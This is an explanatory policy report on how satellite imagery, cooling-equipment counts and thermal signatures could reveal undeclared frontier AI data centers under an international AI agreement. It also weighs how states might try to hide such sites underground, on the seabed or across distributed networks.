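# Power, cooling and satellite signatures as means of finding hidden AI data centers

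## How much power frontier AI uses, and why that bears on hiding it

Several proposed international agreements would halt or restrict the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. A frontier training run, the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time, takes tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, and the data centers that house them use electricity on the scale of heavy industry. Power is therefore central to whether a state that joined such an agreement could still run a secret site large enough to matter.

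Members of an agreement would have to report their large data centers. An undeclared data center is one whose owner should have reported it but did not. A government could look for one using its national technical means, an arms-control term for a state's own ways of watching another without its consent, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Satellites can photograph a site in visible and near-infrared light (optical imagery) or record the heat its surfaces give off (thermal imagery). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates both types of imagery as highly feasible within a year.

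Some analysts think attempts to hide a frontier-scale AI data center would fail, because using that much power requires cooling and electrical equipment that satellites can photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten, in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), judge that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts (MW) when nobody is trying to hide them. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), expect satellite images to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

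Others answer that a determined state could bury the site, disguise it as a factory or divide the work among smaller sites. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider underground or disguised sites on land a more likely way to hide a data center than putting it on the seabed. Even Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden site with the capacity of 100,000 leading chips if its owner makes an effort to conceal it.

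### From chips to heat

AI training consists of an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations called floating-point operations, or FLOP. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in late 2022. It performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, twice that on less precise 8-bit numbers, and is rated at 700 watts.

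Strictly speaking, that rating refers to heat. The glossary of *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the research organization Epoch AI, defines it as the amount of heat that a chip's cooling system is designed to manage. A chip moves nothing and stores almost no energy, so nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat. The same is true of the memory, network switches and power supplies around it. The heat has to leave the building about as fast as the electricity arrives, or the machines overheat. A site that draws 100 MW must get rid of close to 100 MW of heat for as long as it runs, which is why, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the cooling equipment of modern AI data centers usually stands outdoors or on the roof. Better chips get more computation out of each unit of electricity, but that electricity still becomes heat.

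Published power figures differ in how much of this chain they include, so two figures may not be comparable. IT power is the electricity a data center's computers use, excluding cooling and other overhead. Facility power is all the electricity the data center uses, typically 20 to 50% more than IT power. When Epoch AI has no better evidence about a site, it estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for everyone else.

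The chips account for less than half of the total power. Teague and colleagues put 100,000 H100s at about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with servers and switches included. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 10 MW for 10,000 H100s, or 1,000 watts each, which leaves out much of the overhead. Under Epoch AI's fuller allowance, the same 10,000 chips would need 17 MW. The difference matters little for a gigawatt (1,000 MW) site, but it matters more near 10 MW, where satellite detection may start to fail.

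An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and analysts use it to add up chips of different makes. Epoch AI calculates a site's total by dividing its chips' combined speed on 8-bit numbers by the speed of a single H100. The unit measures computation, so the power needed for each H100-equivalent falls as chips become more efficient. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, performs about 60% more computation per watt by EPRI's figures.

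### The 2024 forecast

The best-known estimate of where frontier power demand was heading is an article that Epoch AI published in August 2024, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* It starts from Llama 3.1 405B, then a new model from Meta. Meta had trained it on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, for a total of about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (The numbers hang together: 16,000 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 72 days would come to about 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed, and large runs get perhaps 40% of full speed in practice.)

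Epoch AI multiplied the H100's 700-watt rating by 1.96 to account for the rest of the server and the network, then by 1.2 for cooling and power distribution. This gives roughly 1,700 watts per H100, or 27 MW for 16,000 of them, about the average consumption of 23,000 American households. Some other data centers draw far more, in the hundreds of megawatts.

The computation behind frontier models had been growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that pace would give a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, some 5,000 times larger than Llama's. Power would grow far less, because Epoch AI expected three things to hold it down:

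- chips that perform four times as much computation per watt
- a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles the computation per watt again
- training runs that last three times as long

Together these make a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 208, and 208 times 27 MW is roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

Epoch AI calls the whole factor of 24 power efficiency, though the tripled duration saves no energy at all. It spreads the same energy over more days, so that a smaller site can do the work. The relation is simple enough to write down:

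power = total computation ÷ (computation per unit of energy × duration)

Based on Epoch AI's figures for 2030, a 5 GW site would complete about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, and the full 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a little over 300. A developer, or a state trying to hide a data center, therefore needs less power if it can wait longer.

A single campus may not be able to get 6 GW by 2030. Epoch AI thought 1 to 5 GW likely to be possible by then. The low end corresponds to a contract Amazon had signed for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the high end to press reports of a 5 GW campus for Microsoft and OpenAI. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility company, had said that sites for 1 GW existed but that a 5 GW site would be hard to find.

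Beyond that, a developer would need decentralized training, in which several distant sites train one model and exchange updates over a network. Epoch AI's range for this is much wider, 2 to 45 GW. In its central case, American data centers grow from about 40 GW of capacity to 90 GW by 2030, other uses take 60 GW, and 30 GW remains for AI. The best-supplied company then puts about a quarter of that, 8 GW, into one run. These figures assume a commercial market with several competitors. A government that could commandeer data centers could use more than a quarter. But the estimate is based on commercial capacity that companies build in the open, so the range is a poor guide to what anyone could assemble in secret.

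Epoch AI compares these sites with aluminum smelters, which are among the industrial plants that use the most power. A large smelter in Australia uses 850 MW, and smelters generally don't use much more than 1 GW. Some existing industrial plants therefore use about as much power as a 1 GW data center would, but none use close to 6 GW.

Epoch AI wrote the article to find out whether the growth of AI training was feasible, and considered power alongside chip production, training data and network delays. Neither the article nor its notes cover satellites, detection or hidden sites. Other writers have inferred from the high power demand that hidden sites would be easy to detect. That inference also assumes that a state breaking the agreement would have to build at the scale of the largest open projects, which the forecast does not establish.

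### The figures since then

By August 2025, the largest training runs drew 100 to 150 MW, according to a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on a cluster that drew 22 MW. For Grok 3, released in February 2025, xAI used at least 100,000 H100s at a Memphis site with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. EPRI projected that the largest single run would draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

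The method is the relation above, put in terms of yearly growth. EPRI assumed that training computation would keep growing 4.2-fold a year, that hardware would gain 33 to 52% a year in efficiency, and that runs would lengthen by 10 to 20% a year. Dividing 4.2 by the midpoints of the other two gives growth in power of about 2.6-fold a year, which is also the paper's central estimate. The 2024 figure of 6 GW falls inside the new range, toward the bottom. Runs of more than 100 days had already become common, and the forecasters doubted that companies in a race would let them grow much longer, so less of the computation could spread out over time. (A state cheating on a halt would feel less of that pressure, since its rivals would have stopped.)

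The upper end may be too high. Sixteen gigawatts for one AI model is more than 1% of all American generating capacity. Epoch AI notes in its own summary that the forecast leaves out most limits on power supply, and that growth on this scale may not be feasible by 2030.

Construction has kept pace so far. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated November 6, the largest site in operation is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns it, Anthropic uses it, and it has about 1,037 MW of IT power. By comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. The table combines these power figures with the computing capacities on Epoch AI's data center hub, and its last column divides one by the other.

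| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Watts of IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,270 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 850 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 810 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 830 |

These figures are estimates, based mostly on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures are also for capacity, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of that. A company also doesn't necessarily use a whole site for one training run.

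Even so, a single campus reached 1 GW, the low end of the 2024 forecast for 2030, about four years early. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for an Amazon site, New Carlisle's facility power comes to more than 1.2 GW. Computing capacity has grown even faster. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A state that wanted to match the open frontier in secret would now have to hide a site that uses as much power as the largest smelters, and within a couple of years it would have to hide one that uses more than any of them.

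But the table also shows that the power needed for a given amount of computing is falling. At about 830 watts per H100-equivalent, the capacity behind Grok 3 would today need around 83 MW of IT power, or 100 to 115 MW for the whole facility, compared with the roughly 150 MW that xAI's site needed. A halt that froze frontier AI at some level would not stop the power needed to reach that level from falling. If an agreement sets a compute threshold (the amount of computing above which it forbids or regulates a training run or a site), each new generation of chips a violator obtains would let it cross that threshold with a smaller site.

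Better training methods also reduce the power needed for a given level of ability, possibly faster. Research cited by EPRI found that over a decade, new algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result in language models by about two-thirds every year. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, matched or beat Llama 3 405B on standard tests with around a tenth of the computation. It needed about 3 MW, compared with 27 MW for Llama. This shows how far the power needed for a given level of ability can fall within months, and 3 MW is already well below the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to become unreliable. Both models are far behind the frontier of late 2026, however, so the comparison doesn't prove that a small site could produce a dangerous system today.

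## The case that satellites would find a large site

Wasil, Reed and colleagues made an early version of this case in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). One of the ten ways they listed to detect a violation is remote sensing, which needs no permission from the country under suspicion. They argued that commercial satellites, which can show details smaller than a meter, could spot specialized cooling units and the movement of computing equipment. They thought infrared images were especially promising for finding concealed sites, because the heat from so many chips is hard to mask. Their paper surveys methods and doesn't test any of them on a real data center. They acknowledged that a state might hide a site underground or pump its heat into a large body of water.

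Later work has added support for the argument. The equipment that brings power into a large site and carries heat out of it is bulky and mostly outdoors. Construction takes around two years, and every satellite pass in that time is another chance to notice the site. Image companies keep archives, so an analyst who becomes suspicious only after the building is finished can still look at images from before it had a roof. Governments can also combine images with informants, customs records and data on electricity use, which Wasil and colleagues list too.

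The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan its inspections. If an AI agreement worked the same way, a government would not have to prove a violation from satellite images, only find something suspicious enough to justify a visit.

### What a data center looks like from above

Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, where power from the grid enters the site. A factory or warehouse may have one of these, but the combination is distinctive. A big flat-roofed building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

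The table draws on Epoch AI's descriptions and on the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study by a trained imagery analyst. (The analyst had also worked on Epoch AI's data center hub, so the two sources are not fully independent.)

| Equipment | Appearance from above | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | Rectangular blocks, each with a few large round fans | Other fan-cooled equipment can look similar |
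| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of boxes with many small fans in a grid | The fans show up only in the sharpest images, with pixels of about 30 cm or less |
| Backup generators | Plain narrow boxes without fans, in evenly spaced rows beside the main hall | Some of the largest sites have much less backup power than they use |
| Substation | A gray lot with transformers, steel frames and cables | In China and the Gulf it may stand inside a building |
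| Gas turbines | Bigger than the backup generators, in neat rows, with round exhaust stacks | The power plant may be somewhere else entirely |

Images with 50 cm pixels are good enough for most of this work. A recent image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. The Federation of American Scientists considers that prohibitive for many researchers, but it is a trivial expense for a government.

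Counting equipment from above has already revealed that one company had more than its permits covered. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. Residents complained, and xAI began dismantling the extra turbines. In July it got approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The aerial photographs came from a flight commissioned for the purpose, which a state hiding a data center would be unlikely to allow. But the October count suggests that satellite images would have been enough to reveal the extra turbines.

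In Memphis, the local utility had published the capacity of one substation, 150 MW. A newer one nearby was about the same size in the images, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. That matched the additional power the utility had said it would deliver.

### Two years of construction

Builders construct data centers in a fairly regular order. They clear the land, lay out the halls, pour foundations, put up a steel frame, and then add the roof and walls. Cooling equipment and substations come shortly before the operator starts testing. The Federation of American Scientists says data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, to November 2021 and the first working building to April 2024, more than 28 months later.

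Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images often enough to track much of a large site's construction. At ten meters per pixel, the images show cleared land and new roofs but not cooling fans. Sharper images from the months before the roof goes on may also show the planned layout of the computer rows.

The Federation of American Scientists tested this kind of tracking on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. Consistent with this, a Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows a perimeter with disturbed earth inside it. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was still nearing completion in August. The Federation notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".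 But Khazna also pushed back its schedule. It first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images suggested xAI's second Memphis site had only 350 MW of cooling.

In both cases a company wanted to appear further along than it was, and the site's location was public, so neither case shows that satellites could find an unannounced site. The first image of Ajman, from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced yards with vehicles and some white storage units. Nothing in it points to a data center rather than any other building project. An analyst watching an unknown site would probably have to wait for the cooling and electrical equipment to appear, and by then most of the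 two years would have passed.

### From fans to megawatts

If an agreement applies only to sites above a certain size, governments also need to know how big a suspect site is. Epoch AI usually estimates size from a site's cooling. Its researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that there is often little direct information about a site's power, and that cooling is a very useful clue.

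An analyst starts by identifying the type of cooling and counting the units. For each unit, the analyst then counts the fans and measures their diameter and the floor space of the whole unit. Epoch AI has compared these features with the rated capacity of hundreds of cooling products, so it can estimate how much heat a unit of that type and size can remove. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

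facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead exists because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, which don't count as IT power. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness at full capacity) is the factor of 1.2 or 1.4 from the previous section.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gives the building 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the flow of water through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute, which allows a check. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, and one such ton is 4,396 watts of heat:

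144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%.

This confirms the capacity of the towers, but not how much power the computers use. The cooling overhead has to lie between 1 and the peak PUE, normally 1.2 for Google, so 210.5 MW of cooling should mean roughly 175 to 210 MW of IT power. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building at only 79 MW. Google may have installed spare towers, or given the building more cooling than its present chips need. Anyone with only the photograph would have overestimated the building's IT power by a factor of two or more. In an inspection regime, an overestimate is the less serious error because it leads to an unnecessary visit rather than a missed site.

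Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the model is nearly exact in both. Where it has another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's results are between 77% and 118% of that figure. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, and the largest error was bigger before that. Product specifications allow the true capacity to be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how hard the equipment runs. The margin given earlier, a factor of 1.4 for about 80% of estimates, is a better guide. With that margin, an estimate of 100 MW would usually mean a true capacity between about 70 and 140 MW.

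Power estimates for individual sites can be uncertain. For the first Colossus site, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations ranged from 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. Other evidence can narrow the range. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI used six separate indicators of power, including substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines. These gave 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

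The model also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook the outdoor units for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. Epoch AI noticed the error because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but an error that inflated the estimate for a small site by half might go unnoticed.

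Amazon's standard buildings are a more serious problem because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, which are the most useful sign of an AI data center. One of these buildings can still hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI's model does not cover these buildings. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as computers pack more power into each square meter.

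Epoch AI has still found such sites. After *The New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff searched satellite images of Madison County, saw freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. The search worked because the newspaper had narrowed the area and Amazon reuses its designs. A state trying to hide a data center could keep its location out of the press and use a different building design.

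### A test in China

Most of the sites above are in the United States, where permits and utility announcements provide much of the information that satellites miss. Outsiders have less information about sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses commercial satellite images and public sources to estimate the size of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia.

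The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, so Cottier and Bye used the cooling towers on the roofs to judge which ones could hold AI chips. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, and so need more cooling. The southern and western zones had many cooling towers, but the northern zone had so few that Cottier and Bye ruled it out as a place for powerful AI chips. That left four apparently complete buildings, with a total IT power capacity of 286 MW according to the cooling model.

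Small details showed which of the four buildings were running. One image has what looks like condensed water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, some fans have colored "ghosts", which appear when fans are moving. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses such signs to estimate that the first building began operating in June 2025, about 20 months after land clearing began. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with 170 MW of IT power between them. This is well below 286 MW because one building was not yet in use, and because Epoch AI scaled its figures down to match reports that only about 76% of racks in the area were occupied.

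Cottier and Bye estimated the three buildings' computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The interval is wide partly because nobody can see the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred the types from Huawei's sales over time, assuming that each chip goes into use about four months after its sale.

Huawei wasn't hiding the campus. Land clearing started with an official ceremony, and the company had published documents about the servers. So the estimate shows that outsiders can gauge the size of a large Chinese data center from commercial images, to within a factor of about two, when they know where it is. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* applies the same cooling model to another site in Inner Mongolia and estimates 221 MW of IT power.

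### Heat as a sign of activity

A satellite can capture vapor or moving fans only if it passes at the right moment. Optical images are also better for tracking construction than operation, because a finished data center looks much the same from month to month. Thermal imagery could help show whether it is running, since a warm chiller or transformer emits more infrared radiation than a cold one, day and night, though thick cloud blocks the view.

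The best public example is a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-meter pixels. SatVu (2025), a British company that operates thermal satellites, released it in December 2025 and said that heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* (2025) pointed out that the image was probably about two years old by then, because the satellite that took it, HotSat-1, had failed in December 2023. A bitcoin mine is a reasonable stand-in for an AI site, since its chips give off heat in the same way. But the Rockdale mine is very large. Space.com noted that the town is home to a 700 MW facility, though SatVu did not say which site the image showed.

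SatVu launched HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026, and says the satellite was built to measure "what is operating, what's idle", and how that changes over time. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) contains the satellite's first pictures, which show three energy sites, in Cuba, India and Australia. HotSat-2 photographed the Cuban site, a refinery, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. The satellite entered commercial service in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported that a third satellite was also sending back images by December.

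For data centers, SatVu's main customers so far seem to be investors. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu promises them evidence that a site has started up, often days or weeks before any public announcement. This is advertising, and SatVu gives no error rates. Still, the physics is sound, and the Federation of American Scientists also expects 3.5-meter images to show useful signs of activity. Epoch AI already uses thermal cameras on drones to work out when data centers start running. But a drone has to fly close to the site, so it would be of little use against a state that refused access.

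If the method works on AI data centers as it did at Rockdale, it would help most with sites that are already under suspicion. If an owner described a large building with chillers as unfinished or disused, a thermal image could show that its cooling equipment and transformers were warm. A cold image would be weaker evidence that a site was inactive, because the site may only have been switched off that day. This is one reason frequent images matter. SatVu eventually aims for 20 passes a day, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*.

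### What images reveal about chips

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. As the Federation of American Scientists summarizes their view, it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use.

The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites cannot see chips, but says images are still valuable for independently checking construction and visible equipment, and for broadly estimating capacity. Evidence on power since 2024 mostly supports this view. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are rough but useful.

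Heim and Pilz still have a point about chips, as Horinger shows. Its 170 MW of IT power support 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2,100 watts each. Colossus 2, which has more efficient chips, uses about 850 watts per H100-equivalent. An analyst who knew only that a site used 170 MW could therefore estimate its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents or at 200,000, depending on which chips they assumed it used. That uncertainty would not matter under a ban on all large undeclared data centers, because either site would be a violation. But if the rule set a compute threshold between those two numbers, someone would have to go inside and look at the chips.

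## The case that a site could be disguised or spread out

Almost all the evidence that satellites can find data centers comes from sites whose owners weren't hiding them. The same methods might fail against a state that planned for satellites from the start, and a state that hid a site well would leave researchers no example to study.

Koopmanschap and Barten rate each detection method twice, once for ordinary sites and once for sites whose owners conceal them. Concealment lowers their rating for satellites from effective to partly effective at 100,000 H100-equivalents, and from effective to ineffective at 10,000. They say concealment is under-investigated and its possibilities are very uncertain, but they still think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide. Electricity use would be harder to check, because the suspected state can withhold its utilities' records.

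### Underground and disguised sites

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections as supplements to stronger methods because a state could get around them. They think a data center that is well hidden and kept highly secret would be hard to find with these methods. Inspectors need to know where to go, and an image may give them no reason to suspect one building over another.

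Teague and colleagues think land is a more likely hiding place than the seabed, because a state could pass off underground digging as mining or civil engineering and technicians could still reach the machines. They say a data center that looked like an ordinary factory would be even easier to hide, since deliveries and staff would attract little attention. They make this comparison briefly at the end of a paper about underwater sites, and they don't estimate how likely either kind of site would be to escape detection.

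A data center might be able to pass for a factory. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellites may struggle to tell data centers from other industrial buildings, and cooling may be the main difference. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also use a lot of electricity around the clock. Bitcoin mines do too, and the US government has identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW.

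Disguising a site does not reduce its power use. With current chips, 100,000 H100-equivalents need around 100 MW, whether they are in a mine or a fake factory. That power has to come from the grid, through lines and a substation, or from the site's own power plant, which needs fuel. A fake factory's visible activity would also have to match its power use. If it used as much electricity as a smelter but shipped no metal, for example, an analyst might become suspicious.

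A buried site would also have to carry its heat to the surface in air or water, because rock conducts heat far too slowly to absorb 100 MW for months. If it used water that warmed by 10°C, it would need about 2.4 cubic meters per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in about 17 minutes. Cooling towers would use much less water, but they are among the first things analysts look for. Thermal images might also expose a disguised site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a data center, unlike many factories, may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly.

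Construction could also expose a hidden data center. Intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction, and the same paper suggests using them to look for buried data centers. A state that moved into an existing mine or factory would have less to build, but it would still have to bring in chips, cooling equipment and transformers. Data centers use many specialized components, so suppliers' records could help reveal a hidden one.

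Baker and colleagues put more weight on the chance that someone involved would reveal a hidden site. They expect an underground or disguised site to cost more and involve more accomplices than an ordinary one. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 to Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would know about a hidden site, such as builders and maintenance staff. However, a state could restrict the work to a small group that it vetted and watched closely, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that AI may reduce the number of people needed.

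A good disguise could fool an analyst who had only photographs, but it would be much less reliable against an intelligence agency that could compare them with power lines, equipment orders and informants' reports.

### On the seabed

Underwater data centers have been studied in more detail. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, using 150 to 200 MW. Submarine cables could supply the power, since they already carry around a gigawatt, and seawater would make cooling easier than on land. At 2 MW per capsule, the site would need 75 to 100 capsules, spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares of seabed.

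Nobody has built anything close to a large, fully underwater AI data center. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers off the Scottish coast from 2018 to 2020, but it drew 240 kW and had no AI chips. A facility near Shanghai that is only partly underwater was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

The heat from a large underwater site would be hard to see from orbit. Optical satellites can't see equipment 30 meters down, and thermal satellites record only the temperature of the surface. By the time the heat got there, it would have spread through a large volume of moving water. A simple formula gives the rise in temperature:

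temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the site × depth of mixing)

Teague and colleagues estimate that a 150 MW site 300 meters wide in very calm water would warm the water by about 0.7°C if the heat mixes through a depth of 35 meters, or 2.4°C if summer layering confines it to 10 meters. A satellite might detect that. But if the water moved ten times faster, the rise would be a tenth as large, which is below the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. A site would therefore be much easier to hide on an open coast than in a lake or sheltered bay.

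Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 km from a nuclear plant in South Korea, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases the water at the surface. A smaller site that released its water below the surface would probably be harder to detect. Newer satellites don't solve this problem. HotSat-2, for example, lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air.

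Listening for the site would also be difficult. Its transformers would hum, but a sensor would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km to pick up the sound, which usually means inside the suspected state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar hum.

Maintenance is a more serious obstacle. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, attributes most of them to faults in chips or their memory. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s, about six times as many as Meta used, would stop about every half hour.

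Software can often recover from an interruption by restarting the work or moving it to other servers, but an underwater site couldn't easily replace hardware that stayed broken. In the worst case, if every one of Meta's interruptions had permanently disabled a server with eight chips, a fifth of the cluster would have been lost by the end of the 54 days. This gives an idea of how many spares an underwater site might need.

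Project Natick gives some reason for optimism, since its servers failed at about an eighth the rate of similar servers on land. Microsoft credited the nitrogen inside the capsule and the absence of people bumping into things. But Teague and colleagues expect the optical links between AI servers to keep failing even in nitrogen, and technicians fix many of those faults by unplugging a part, cleaning it and putting it back. They conclude that a state with enough spare equipment could manage, but that the work would fall far behind schedule.

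The site would be most likely to be caught while it was being built or serviced. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-size submarines, and the capsules would need similar shipyards. Around 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle power cables. Radar satellites can spot these ships at night and through cloud, even when their tracking transponders are off. A state could avoid some of this risk by laying the cable before an agreement took effect or by passing the work off as commercial. Repeated repair trips would be harder to explain. The study supports the idea that a running site could escape detection, but it suggests that the seabed is a poor choice for anyone who could build on land.

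### Splitting the work among large sites

A state could also use decentralized training, which spreads the work across several sites. To train a model, computers repeatedly process a batch of data, work out how to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior), and make the adjustments. Each site can keep a copy of the model and process part of the batch. The sites then combine their adjustments over a network before starting the next batch.

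Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) works through a 10 GW example with 23 data centers near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of optical fiber. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and training takes 1.8 million steps over 100 days, or about 4.8 seconds per step.

Signals take only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending the adjustments takes longer, about 190 milliseconds, even over connections with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even if the computers sat idle while they waited, this would add at most 5%, or five days, to the training time. The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion cost of building the data centers, excluding chips.

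The example makes a strong case that distance doesn't prevent large training runs, and Nvidia has already trained a model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. But the plan would fail as a way of hiding, because a state would have to conceal 23 conspicuous sites instead of one. Each site would use 300 to 800 MW, so even the smallest would be a large industrial plant with its own cooling and electrical equipment.

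A state would have to divide 10 GW among about 1,000 sites to keep each one below 10 MW, where satellite detection becomes less reliable. Epoch AI says this would require different methods and bring little benefit, "except perhaps for concealing them."

The number of sites needed falls quickly for smaller training runs. Matching the largest data center now operating, at about 1.2 GW, would take at least 120 sites. Matching the computing capacity behind Grok 3 would take only about a dozen, because current chips could provide it with 100 to 115 MW. Spreading out therefore looks hopeless for a state trying to keep up with the open frontier, but much more plausible for one trying to reproduce the frontier results of early 2025.

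### Training over the internet

Dedicated fiber is expensive, and a private network linking secret sites would be a clue. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between companies that link several large clusters and communities that train models over the internet. Internet connections are slower, so each community site trains alone for many steps before sharing its adjustments, often compressed.

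The best recent demonstration of distributed training is *Covenant-72B* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections. It performed about as well as some older models of similar size trained in conventional data centers. The computers spent 94.5% of their time on training rather than waiting for the network. The run took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly an eightieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

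At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the largest training runs over the internet at about a thousandth of the size of frontier runs. They had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that the trends will last that long, mainly because small companies and volunteers won't be able to gather enough chips. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

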